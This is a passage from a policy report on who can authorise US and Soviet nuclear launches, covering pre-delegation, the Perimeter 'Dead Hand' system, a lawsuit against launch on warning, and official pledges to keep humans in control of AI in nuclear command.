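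Someone checking a plan should ask the lawyers to list, for each option, the circumstances in which they considered it lawful. An officer could compare a one-page list with the actual situation in a minute or two. Without the list, the officer would know that a lawyer had approved the strike but not what circumstances the lawyer had assumed.

### Sharing the decision

Several proposals would require someone besides the president to agree to a first strike. National security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman want the secretary of defense to certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Their rule would not apply during an enemy attack. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would have the secretary certify to Congress that a first strike order was valid and legal.

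The oldest objection to requiring a second official's consent is that an enemy could paralyze the country by killing either that official or the president. Suppose the president has a 90 percent chance of being reachable, so the country cannot respond 10 percent of the time. If a second official with the same chance must also agree, that figure rises to 19 percent. If any one of three such officials can give the second consent, it is only about 10.1 percent. This assumes that the same bomb would not kill all of them, so at least one should be far from Washington. Betts and Waxman would allow substitutes for both the president and the second official and suspend the rule under attack, which removes most of the problem.

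The critics' other objections are stronger. Knight-Boyle objects that unelected officials would gain what amounts to a veto over an elected president. Those officials would also owe their jobs to the president, so they might not be much of a check. Jonas, in *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, objects to including the attorney general while leaving out the vice president, who is first in the line of succession. The vice president is elected and cannot be fired by the president, and so is more independent. But certifying that a strike is legal is a lawyer's job, and many vice presidents have not been lawyers.

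Other countries have tried shared control. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, a launch order in Pakistan requires consensus in a council. This shows that a nuclear state can adopt such a rule, but not that the council would agree in time or stand up to a powerful member.

A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would instead give the decision to Congress, forbidding a nuclear first strike without its approval. The constitutional argument for the bill is strong when the country is at peace, since a first strike would plainly start a war. It is weaker when Congress has already authorized a war and the question is which weapons to use. Lawyers would also have to decide when an enemy attack is close enough for the president to act alone. McKeon thought it would be a clear case if missiles were on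 launch pads and good intelligence showed they were about to be fired at the United States, but not if an enemy merely had a nuclear weapon.

Allies might object to limits on first use. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain willing to use its own against an enemy that does them extreme damage. If they lost confidence in that promise, some might build their own weapons. Dumbacher still sees restraints on a mistaken first strike as a promising area for reform.

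Rudesill proposes a law that would leave the final choice with the president but, whenever an attack is not imminent, require the National Security Council to consider nuclear and non-nuclear options with lawyers present. Congress already regulates covert action in a similar way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends consulting the attorney general and briefing congressional leaders at least once a year on the president's guidance for nuclear use. A president could adopt such procedures without a new law, but could then waive them when they were needed.

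Defenders of sole authority say voters choose one person to make this decision, and that a single decision-maker can act fast and leave no doubt about whose order counts. All three witnesses in 2017 were wary of legislation. McKeon thought changing the system because of distrust in one president would set a bad precedent, and Kehler feared it would weaken deterrence and the crews' confidence. Knight-Boyle, who is much more critical of the system, still concludes that it may be the best available as long as nuclear weapons exist.

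These arguments are persuasive for a response to an attack, but much less so for a first strike in a crisis that leaves hours or days to decide, when speed matters little and a mistake would be just as serious. Critics of certification also tend to overlook how it would help a commander who doubts a first-strike order. Today that commander has to risk prison by calling the order unlawful. Under a certification law, the commander could lawfully wait if a signature were missing, without accusing the president of anything.

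A president could still fire a secretary who refused to sign, but that would take time and other officials would notice. The present rules don't guarantee either. Dumbacher reports that few members of Congress have backed the bills to restrict first strikes, and thinks the bills are unlikely to advance.

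## Retaliation when the leaders may be dead

A launch order normally starts with a president who is alive and can reach the Pentagon. An enemy could try to prevent such an order in the first minutes of a war by destroying Washington or cutting its communications. If nobody else could give the order, a few warheads might stop thousands from being launched in reply. But if the forces can fire without their leaders, they might also fire after an accident or a misunderstanding.

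The United States prepared for the possible death of its leaders through pre-delegation, which gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system of sensors, bunkers and rockets that could send the launch order after an attack on Moscow.

### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against aircraft. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorization, and officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions. Burr (2001) describes how Eisenhower tightened their drafts so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought giving that authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions,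 and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else.

The permission depended on what the enemy had attacked. The table follows a summary of the declassified papers by the National Security Archive.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers on their way to the United States, or a submarine about to fire at it | Use nuclear weapons against them without consulting the president |
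| Attack on American forces overseas | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
| Attack on the United States by Soviet strategic forces | The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on the Soviet Union |

In the second and third cases, the commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president or a successor, unless the delay would endanger his command. The permission ended as soon as he could reach either of them. Burr points out that an attack on forces overseas did not have to be nuclear, so a Soviet tank offensive in West Germany could have been enough.

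The Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to Strategic Air Command, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, also required commanders to confirm, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred". According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, the former missile launch officer, says that commanders with advance permission had to wait for this confirmation but not for evidence of massive destruction. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. A surviving president could therefore have stopped bombers after a commander had sent them, but not missiles.

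The requirement that the president be out of reach was a weaker safeguard, because communications often failed in peacetime. Daniel Ellsberg, the Pentagon analyst, later wrote that the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day. By his account, the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed his authority down to officers who often lost contact with Hawaii. Eisenhower had specifically wanted to prevent this further delegation. He could hardly have learned of it from the certificates, which recorded only who had read the instructions.

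### What Johnson found in them

Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in force, and Lyndon Johnson approved a simplified version in March 1964. Burr (2012) published an aide's notes from Johnson's briefing that month in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*. If commanders could not reach the president, they were to turn to the vice president, or, if there was none, to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. The vice presidency was vacant at the time, and the speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency by law, so in a crisis the speaker and McNamara might each have believed that the decision was his.

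Later that year Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent, spoke publicly about commanders' advance authority, and Johnson denied that they had any. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested a statement in case Eisenhower accused Johnson of deception. Johnson did not correct the record.

The instructions also gave commanders less choice than the president had. If the Soviet Union or China launched a nuclear attack and the president and his successors could not be reached as a result, commanders were to retaliate against the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a general explained in March 1964 that this meant every communist country in the bloc except Yugoslavia. The war plan already let a president spare China, but a commander following Johnson's instructions after Soviet missiles had killed him would have attacked China too.

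This lasted until October 14, 1968, when Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, recommended changes at a White House meeting. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) show that the old orders called for a full nuclear response against both countries. Clifford noted that an attack might be accidental. Under the new orders, a commander could respond against one country and on a limited scale, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the change, and Johnson approved it the next day.

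Nobody at the meeting defined a limited response, and the war plan had no small options in 1968. A commander who wanted to use the new freedom would have had to improvise while cut off from Washington. Still, the review removed an order to attack a country that might have done nothing. Someone could have found the problem years earlier by comparing the instructions with the war plan, but very few people were allowed to see both. Burr reports that even the people who wrote top secret studies of vulnerable communications could not freely discuss the advance permissions.

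### Who could decide today

Much less is known about later practice. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that forms of pre-delegation lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumably continued, and that the military held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. If so, rules, not a lock, would have restrained a commander cut off from the president. In 1998, unnamed sources told reporters that some elements of pre-delegation still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. As of 2012, Burr could not establish whether pre-delegation survived or whether plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it.

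Those plans and pre-delegation solve different parts of the problem. A successor has the legal authority to decide but may be hard to find, and must persuade officers that everyone higher in the line of succession is dead or out of reach. A commander in an aircraft may have working radios but lack that authority. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command always kept a command post in the air with a general on board, in case an attack destroyed its headquarters. Without an order from a president or successor, that general would have needed advance permission to launch anything. A reviewer told that the command aircraft would survive should therefore also ask whose order its crew would need.

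### How Perimeter works

Soviet engineers designed Perimeter in the 1970s to keep a sudden attack on Moscow from paralyzing the missile force. Some people called it *Mertvaya Ruka*, or Dead Hand, according to Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Accounts of it differ, but most describe something like these steps:

1. In a crisis, senior leaders or the General Staff, the top military headquarters, switch the system on. By Blair's account, they send a radio bunker south of Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
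2. Sensors look for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. The system also checks whether the bunker can still communicate with the General Staff.
3. If there have been explosions and the General Staff is silent, the bunker sends a launch order to special command rockets.
4. The command rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the order. The nuclear missiles then launch without any action by their own crews.

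In a test on November 13, 1984, the General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket from a test site at Kapustin Yar, and the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence watched the test but at first saw nothing unusual about it. The test showed that the order could reach a missile. Blair does not say that sensors triggered the test, so it is weak evidence that the system could fire by itself.

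The third step is the most uncertain. The journalist David Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, describes duty officers in a deep concrete bunker who could launch the command rockets if they had permission from above, evidence of nuclear strikes and no communications. Blair describes only a small team carrying out "mechanical procedures" in an otherwise automatic system. Both accounts may describe the same people, but they differ on whether those people decide to launch or only operate a switch.

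Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, whether any officer there would just launch, since he would have a checklist and every reason to think his country had been destroyed. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

### Was there a fully automatic version?

In 1992 and 1993 an American researcher, John Hines, asked about Dead Hand in interviews with four men who had worked on Soviet nuclear forces. The Pentagon paid for the research. Three of the interviews are in OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, and the fourth is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

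| Who | Former job | What he said about an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | General responsible for the missile forces' control systems | It existed, nobody had to push a button, and it would be switched on only in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Communist Party official for the defense industry | It was one of two ways to launch the command rockets, and a leader had to unblock it first |
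| Andrian Danilevich | General and senior adviser on the General Staff | The General Staff had the idea but rejected it as too dangerous |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile designer | He designed it, but the head of the General Staff rejected it and it "was never realized" |

Danilevich feared that such a system could start a nuclear war by accident. He also thought it unnecessary, because several headquarters could send the launch order and mobile missiles and submarines would survive an attack. A tenth of the original force would be enough to do unacceptable damage. Surikov did not say why Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, had rejected his design. But he said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines nine months earlier that the system was in place.

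Both men were in a position to know, so one of them was mistaken, misleading Hines, or talking about a different version of the system. Another Soviet general told Hines that Danilevich knew more than Korobushin about nuclear strategy, but Korobushin had worked on the control equipment itself. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) does not resolve the disagreement. Surikov's account seems the most persuasive, since a designer would have little reason to deny that his own system had been built. That makes a bunker staffed by officers more likely than a fully automatic trigger, but the evidence is limited to four recollections and a few later interviews.

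Even in Korobushin's account, a person had to switch the system on. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin answered only that it was normally off. That would not prevent an earthquake from triggering it during a crisis, when it might be switched on.

Russian officials have since confirmed that Perimeter exists without explaining how it works. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that the system was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired missile forces general, said in 2018 that it was functioning and had been improved. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, brought up the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. In these remarks, none of the three men said whether officers in the bunker still have to act.

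### Who can still say no, and what they know

| Arrangement | Last person who can stop retaliation | What that person would know |
|---|---|---|
| American instructions before 1968 | The commander, then the crews | That there had been a nuclear attack and the president could not be reached; the orders still called for attacking both communist powers |
| American instructions after 1968 | The commander, then the crews | The same, but the commander could choose the country and the scale |
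| Perimeter with officers who decide | The officers in the bunker | That leaders had given permission, sensors had detected explosions and Moscow was silent |
| Perimeter with an automatic trigger | Whoever switched it on | That an attack seemed possible; there might have been no explosion yet |

An American commander would have prevented the launch by doing nothing, and so would the officers in the bunker, if they had a real decision to make. An automatic trigger would launch the missiles unless someone reached the controls in time to stop them.

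Perimeter's sensors have one advantage over a warning radar, which is that they respond to explosions that have already happened. But they cannot show who caused an explosion or why. If a terrorist bomb or an accidental launch destroyed central Moscow during a crisis, the light, shock and radiation would all be real, and communications with the General Staff would probably fail at the same moment, so a single explosion would meet every condition. Officers in a bunker might wonder why there had been only one. Clifford had much the same worry about an accidental attack on the United States, and the remedy in 1968 was to give the commander more room for judgment.

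### Does a dead hand make leaders more patient?

Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and he could switch the system off. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads", according to Thompson's article, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. This would also explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, since Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders without being known to the enemy, but could not deter an enemy who didn't know about it.

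The reasoning is sound, but the Soviets followed it only to a limited extent. Korobushin told Hines that his main objective had been a system that could launch missiles as soon as sensors detected an attack, and he believed he had achieved it. An order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Kataev said leaders could also use the command rockets themselves when there was too little time for the normal launch procedure. The same equipment could therefore help a leader either wait for the first explosion or launch before it.

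Switching the system on is also risky. The leader would probably do it at the most dangerous point in a crisis, and might then be unable to switch it off if communications failed for some ordinary reason.

An automatic trigger gives a president reason to wait because it assures retaliation. A president who trusts the submarines to survive, and trusts a successor or commander to give them the order, has the same reason. The trigger adds protection only if the officers would refuse that order, and their refusal might be the last chance to stop a mistake.

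### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued on the website War on the Rocks that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were cutting the time between warning and impact so far that a president might be unable to respond. They proposed an automated system for the United States, based on artificial intelligence, that would detect an attack, select a response decided on in advance and direct the forces.

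The president could then refuse only in peacetime, when approving the responses, without knowing anything about the actual attack. If the system acted before the first explosion, it would also depend on the kind of warning data that proved false at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, and no duty officer would have time to notice that the numbers looked wrong.

A month later Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence center, rejected the idea when asked about it. He was enthusiastic about using artificial intelligence elsewhere in the military, but he wanted people to make this decision. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes a discussion of automated command with two former officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, and summarizes their view as "Russia needs such a system and the United States does not." The difference may be partly because a country with most of its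 weapons hidden at sea has less reason to hurry. Danilevich told Hines that in the early 1990s about 60 percent of American nuclear strength was on submarines, compared with 30 percent of Russia's.

McGuire insisted that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. But he added that "all bets are off" once they start flying "either way", and that artificial intelligence might then make some decisions about their use. If an enemy had just destroyed Washington, nuclear weapons would already be flying before any American had decided to use them, so it is unclear whether his rule would still require a person to order the first American launch.

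Lowther and McGiffin were right that a president might have too little time. But helping a successor contact the submarines would address that danger and leave the decision with someone who could find out what had happened.

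## Whether the decision may lawfully be given to a machine

No American court has ruled on a system like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, which would detect an attack and launch a response by itself. The closest case dates from the 1980s, when Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger over launch on warning. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985).

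Johnson lost, and the courts never ruled on his constitutional claim. Since 2022 American officials have promised in several documents to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different steps and would be hard to enforce.

### Johnson's two arguments

Johnson asked the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. He defined launch on warning as any set of procedures that could launch nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. He attached Hart and Goldwater's report on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 to his complaint.

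*Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985) is the transcript of an appeal hearing at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on July 10, 1985. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, first argued that if the United States launched in peacetime because of a false alarm, it would start a nuclear war without a vote by Congress, which alone has the power to declare war.

Brisson's second argument was that launch on warning delegated the president's constitutional power as commander in chief to a computer and removed the president's ability to exercise discretion. Johnson made his case to programmers in August 1985 in "Can a Computer Declare War?", an article for the RISKS Forum (1985), an online digest about the dangers of computers.

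The judges asked whether Congress could fix the problem by approving launch on warning. Brisson said that approval would answer the first argument but not the second. If the court had accepted the second argument, even Congress and the president together could not have given the decision to a computer without a constitutional amendment.

She also said that Johnson would have no objection if the country was already at war. This fits the argument about Congress, since a declaration of war matters less once the fighting has started. It is hard to reconcile with the argument about the president, because a computer is no more entitled to exercise the president's judgment in a conventional war than in peacetime. An exception for wartime would also have excluded the most dangerous cases from his objection. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, pointed out that officers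 would be less ready to blame a computer error for a warning during a war or great tension.

The second argument also had a factual weakness. One judge summarized Johnson's theory as a launch in which "no human being will be involved", but the option in the war plan required an order from the president or a successor. Johnson had a stronger argument that a president would have too little time to use any judgment. A court would then have had to decide how many minutes the Constitution requires, and it is hard to see what a judge could base that number on.

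### The government's reply

A district court had dismissed the suit on July 18, 1984, because it raised a "political question", a dispute that judges leave to Congress and the president. The Supreme Court set out tests for such questions in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Two of the tests came up on appeal, namely whether the Constitution assigns the matter to another branch of government and whether a court has any legal standard for deciding it.

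John Penrose, the government's lawyer, argued that launch on warning was not a matter for the courts. He did not defend it as a policy, and told the judges that the issue was not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president, and that judges had no workable standard for deciding this case.

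Penrose also denied that the case was about declaring war. He said that presidents may send forces into combat for a limited time without a declaration, and that the War Powers Act provides a procedure for it. When a judge asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be a limited military action, Penrose said it would be limited in time, and the judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone."

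The judges also tested Penrose's claim that Congress had approved the capability by paying for it. One objected that an appropriation is not congressional approval. Brisson had discussed the suits against the Vietnam War, in which courts declined to intervene partly because Congress had funded the fighting and passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. She said Congress had given no such approval for launch on warning. Penrose's claim was particularly weak because the same satellites and missiles also serve a president who intends to wait, so a member of Congress could vote to fund all of them and still oppose launching on warning.

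Under further questioning, Penrose conceded that courts can sometimes decide whether a president is waging war unconstitutionally. His example was a long war that a president continued after Congress had refused to declare it.

Another line of questions helped the government. A judge imagined foreign bombers approaching the United States around the time of Pearl Harbor, and asked whether the president would have to let the bombs fall and convene Congress before sending up fighters or attacking the airfield the bombers had come from. Penrose said no, and few constitutional lawyers would disagree. The example assumed a real attack, but the same judge recognized that a computer might lead the country to respond to an attack that was not happening, and "start the war rather than defend ourselves". Nobody at the hearing settled whether a president's power to repel an attack covers an honest mistake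 about whether there is one.

### The ruling of November 1985

The appeal depended on a simpler question. Early in the hearing, the judges had asked Brisson whether launch on warning existed or the government was only developing it. She first said that the complaint alleged it existed, then that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible". When a judge suggested that the government had not implemented it, she agreed, but added that the equipment and procedures were in place and that Johnson might need to amend the complaint.

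In November the appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds from the district court. According to the Los Angeles Times, the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot give "advisory" opinions about a policy that may never exist. The court therefore did not decide whether launch on warning was a political question or whether it was constitutional.

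The court could fairly say that nobody had shown an official policy of launching on warning. But the SIOP had included that option since 1979, and crews were ready to carry it out if a president ordered it.

Officials discussed some of this publicly. Borning quotes General Ellis of Strategic Air Command testifying that launch on warning was an option the country had and must maintain. In May 1983 Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that the new MX missiles would be vulnerable in their silos only if the United States chose to "ride out the attack". They refused to say whether the country was moving toward launching under attack.

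The ambiguity was meant to leave Moscow uncertain, but it also made a lawsuit much harder to win. The documents that could have settled the factual question were secret, and Johnson had chosen not to seek testimony from officers about their orders. Brisson told the judges that Johnson wanted to rely on public knowledge and obtain a declaration first. She suggested that members of the armed forces might then come forward, and that a court could issue an injunction based on their evidence. This cautious plan left Johnson without the proof that the appeals court wanted.

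### Later and related suits

Johnson's second case, *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*, was before a federal court in San Francisco when Borning wrote in 1987. This time Johnson alleged that the secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He kept his argument about Congress but changed the one about the president, now arguing that the warning time would be too short for the president to decide, so the decision would fall to subordinates.

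The danger in the 1980s was that officers with advance permission, or advisers hurrying a president through a list, might take over the decision. A computer could not have done so. In 1988 an appeals court considered a Californian's challenge to launch on warning, and Circuit Judge Beezer wrote the opinion. No court has declared the practice unconstitutional.

Other opponents of nuclear weapons met the same obstacle. British women living within 100 miles of the American base at Greenham Common joined members of Congress in a suit against the deployment of cruise missiles there. The members of Congress argued that the deployment took away their power to declare war. Edelstein (1984) dismissed the suit in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan*, 13 days after Johnson's first defeat. The judge found no standards a court could use to resolve decisions about deploying the missiles,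 according to *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal.

A group in Oregon got further than Johnson with a narrower suit. It challenged the Air Force's environmental review of radio towers for the Ground Wave Emergency Network, which the Air Force was building to carry messages through the interference from nuclear explosions. ELR's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988) reports that the same appeals court that had ruled against Johnson in 1985 held that the group could sue, because its members lived near the towers or used the land. The court did not treat the case as a political question, since the group was not challenging defense policy. The group still lost, because the court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war before building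 a tower.

### Shooting at missiles and shooting back

Johnson's suit did not cover defensive weapons. When the judges asked about Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense plan that critics called "Star Wars", Brisson said the declaration he wanted would not cover interceptors.

Senators had already asked Reagan's officials about computers in that program. A defense that hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning would have to fire within a few minutes of their launch, possibly before anyone could reach the president. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he would be out of the decision. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, said he had not told him. When Joseph Biden asked about the president making a mistake, Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, suggested that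 technology might prevent one. Biden replied that this convinced him he did not want Cooper running the program.

A good reason to treat interceptors differently is that firing one at a nonexistent missile would probably kill nobody, while a mistaken retaliatory strike could kill millions. The difference would be smaller if the other side mistook the interceptors for an attack. Nobody could test the defense properly beforehand, either, since, as Borning noted, its software would be the most complex ever written and only a nuclear war would fully test it.

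The physicist Richard Garwin, who accepted some risk of error for the sake of deterrence, proposed a plan that fell between a human decision and an automatic one. If American submarines became vulnerable, the country would prepare to launch about 50 Minuteman missiles as soon as satellites detected a massive attack. Officials would settle the whole response in advance, so the president or whoever was in charge would only have to judge whether the attack was under way. The missiles could take off unarmed, and a coded command could arm their warheads later.

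Borning objected that Garwin's plan relied on infrared satellites alone, without radar confirmation, and that Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles coming could hardly know they were unarmed. The plan also shows how little human involvement might satisfy a rule requiring a human decision. A person would have confirmed one fact, and everything else would have followed from choices others had made in peacetime.

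### What the official promises cover

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, recommended that nuclear states affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists what those states have promised since. The table compares four texts relevant to American policy.

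| Text | Wording | Information for the president | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A person "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions | Covered | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |
| Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
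| Section 1638 of the 2025 defense act, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not mentioned | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Covered | Assumed to be the president's | Covered |

The gaps would matter if a program combined satellite and radar data and sent the president a report that an attack was under way, without any officer judging the report first. Using such a program would break the promises of 2022 and 2026. It would be consistent with the Biden-Xi statement, because a person would still decide whether to launch, and with the words of section 1638 about execution.

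The Biden-Xi statement would also allow a program to fire the missiles without their crews after receiving a president's genuine order, since a person made the decision. The other three would not. A machine that decided on its own to start a nuclear war would violate all four.

The sentence in section 1638 that covers human action also mentions the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including how weapons function and the validation of messages from command authorities. A program that accepted a forged launch order would therefore be a problem under the law even if crews still turned the keys, but it is not obvious that the same is true of a program that falsely reported an attack.

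### Small changes in the wording

The 2026 report resembles the 2022 review but drops the phrase "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases". The Arms Control Association describes the 2026 report as reaffirming the policy.

The old phrase could be read to require a person at every critical step in preparing information for the president. One person somewhere in the process, such as an officer who reads out a computer's conclusion, might satisfy the new wording. But the word "critical" had also let officials exempt a step by calling it routine, and the new wording removes that exemption. Without an official explanation, nobody outside the government can tell whether the drafters intended either change or just wanted a shorter sentence.

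"In all cases" seems to rule out exceptions in the middle of a nuclear war, when Chris McGuire, the former official, thought machines might make some decisions. But the sentence refers to the president's decisions, so it is unclear whether the promise would apply if the president and every successor were out of reach and a commander acted on advance permission. The 2022 review and section 1638 have the same gap, but the Biden-Xi statement does not, because it refers to the decision without naming who makes it.

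The 2022 and 2026 texts both cover decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to initiate it. A program that decided when to stop firing would therefore also need human involvement, at least where it informed or carried out the president's choice. The other two texts do not mention ending a nuclear war.

The phrase "in the loop" is harder to interpret. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is in the loop if the weapon needs a human operator to select specific targets and authorize an attack on them. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine, but the machine does not need their approval to proceed. These definitions work reasonably well for a missile or a drone but are little help with a warning computer, which selects no targets and fires nothing. It is unclear whether an officer who sees only the final assessment, and not the sensor data, is in the loop for "informing"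 the president.

None of the four texts sets a minimum time for the decision or requires that the person making it be able to see the evidence. A president with three minutes and one computer's report would satisfy the wording of all four. Johnson's second complaint, about a president with no time to decide, would be as hard to answer today as in 1987.

### Who could enforce them

The Nuclear Posture Review states the executive branch's own policy. The secretary of defense can order planners and engineers to follow it, and a commander can reject a system that does not comply. But a president can change the policy, and no outsider has an obvious right to enforce it. The Biden administration issued the 2022 review, and Colby told senators in March 2026 that there would probably not be a new one. The May 2026 report is therefore the best public evidence that the Trump administration has kept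 the commitment.

That report went to the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They can quote it to American diplomats, which might embarrass an administration that abandoned the promise, but they cannot inspect American warning computers to check whether the promise is being kept.

Biden and Xi made a joint affirmation with no treaty, inspections or penalty, so each government has to trust the other to keep to it. It was still useful, because China had not previously agreed on such language with the United States. But according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states have no active talks about how to put the principle into practice.

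Section 1638 is the only one of the four in an act of Congress. It declares as a statement of policy that artificial intelligence "should not compromise" the principle. It does not forbid a particular system, require anyone to certify compliance or set a penalty. Congress could still use it to question officials at a hearing or to justify refusing money. Someone who tried to enforce it in court would face most of Johnson's difficulties, starting with the need to prove what a secret system does.

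Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a stricter rule in April 2023. Their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred federal money for using an autonomous system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. It did not become law. One advantage of a spending ban over a statement of policy is that auditors can ask what the Pentagon bought and what the equipment is allowed to do. But the bill dealt with targeting and launch, so it probably would not have covered a program that only produced a false warning.

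### What other governments have promised

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In its own strategy, published that June, Britain promised only to maintain "human political control" at all times. A prime minister who approved an automatic system in peacetime could claim to have kept the British promise but not the joint one.

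Russia told the treaty conference in 2026 that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Perimeter might meet that standard even if it had a fully automatic trigger, since a leader would have to switch it on. In 2024 Russia had objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. Russia is right about the definitions, although the objection also suits a country that wants no new limits.

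China's 2025 white paper on arms control calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for weapons to be under human control. Responsibility is the weaker requirement, because a government can hold a person responsible for a launch they had no chance to stop. In February 2026 India promised to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, and Pakistan has said it supports the principle.

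A more enforceable American rule would have to require a specific act that can be verified. Congress could require the secretary of defense to certify, before any artificial intelligence program handles warning data or launch orders, which officer must approve its output and what evidence that officer will see. The certificate could be secret as long as the armed services committees received it. It would be much easier to prove that the secretary had not signed a certificate than that no human had exercised judgment. The Oregon case also suggests that judges are more willing to hear a complaint about a required review than one about how the country should fight a nuclear war.

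## Adding artificial intelligence to planning and warning

The commanders of American nuclear forces have said publicly that they want artificial intelligence (AI) to help them plan and decide faster. By late 2026, according to public sources, they were using it for logistics and network security, and companies and Pentagon offices were developing it for missile warning. No public evidence showed that AI had chosen a target or a weapon in the nuclear war plan.

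### What Strategic Command wants and what it has

General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command before Correll, said in October 2024 that AI would provide "decision advantage" and help combine conventional and nuclear forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). He also wanted a human decision "in the loop". The following March he told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", in testimony that Shanahan quotes. Correll has said that the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI in areas such as sensing, planning and command will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

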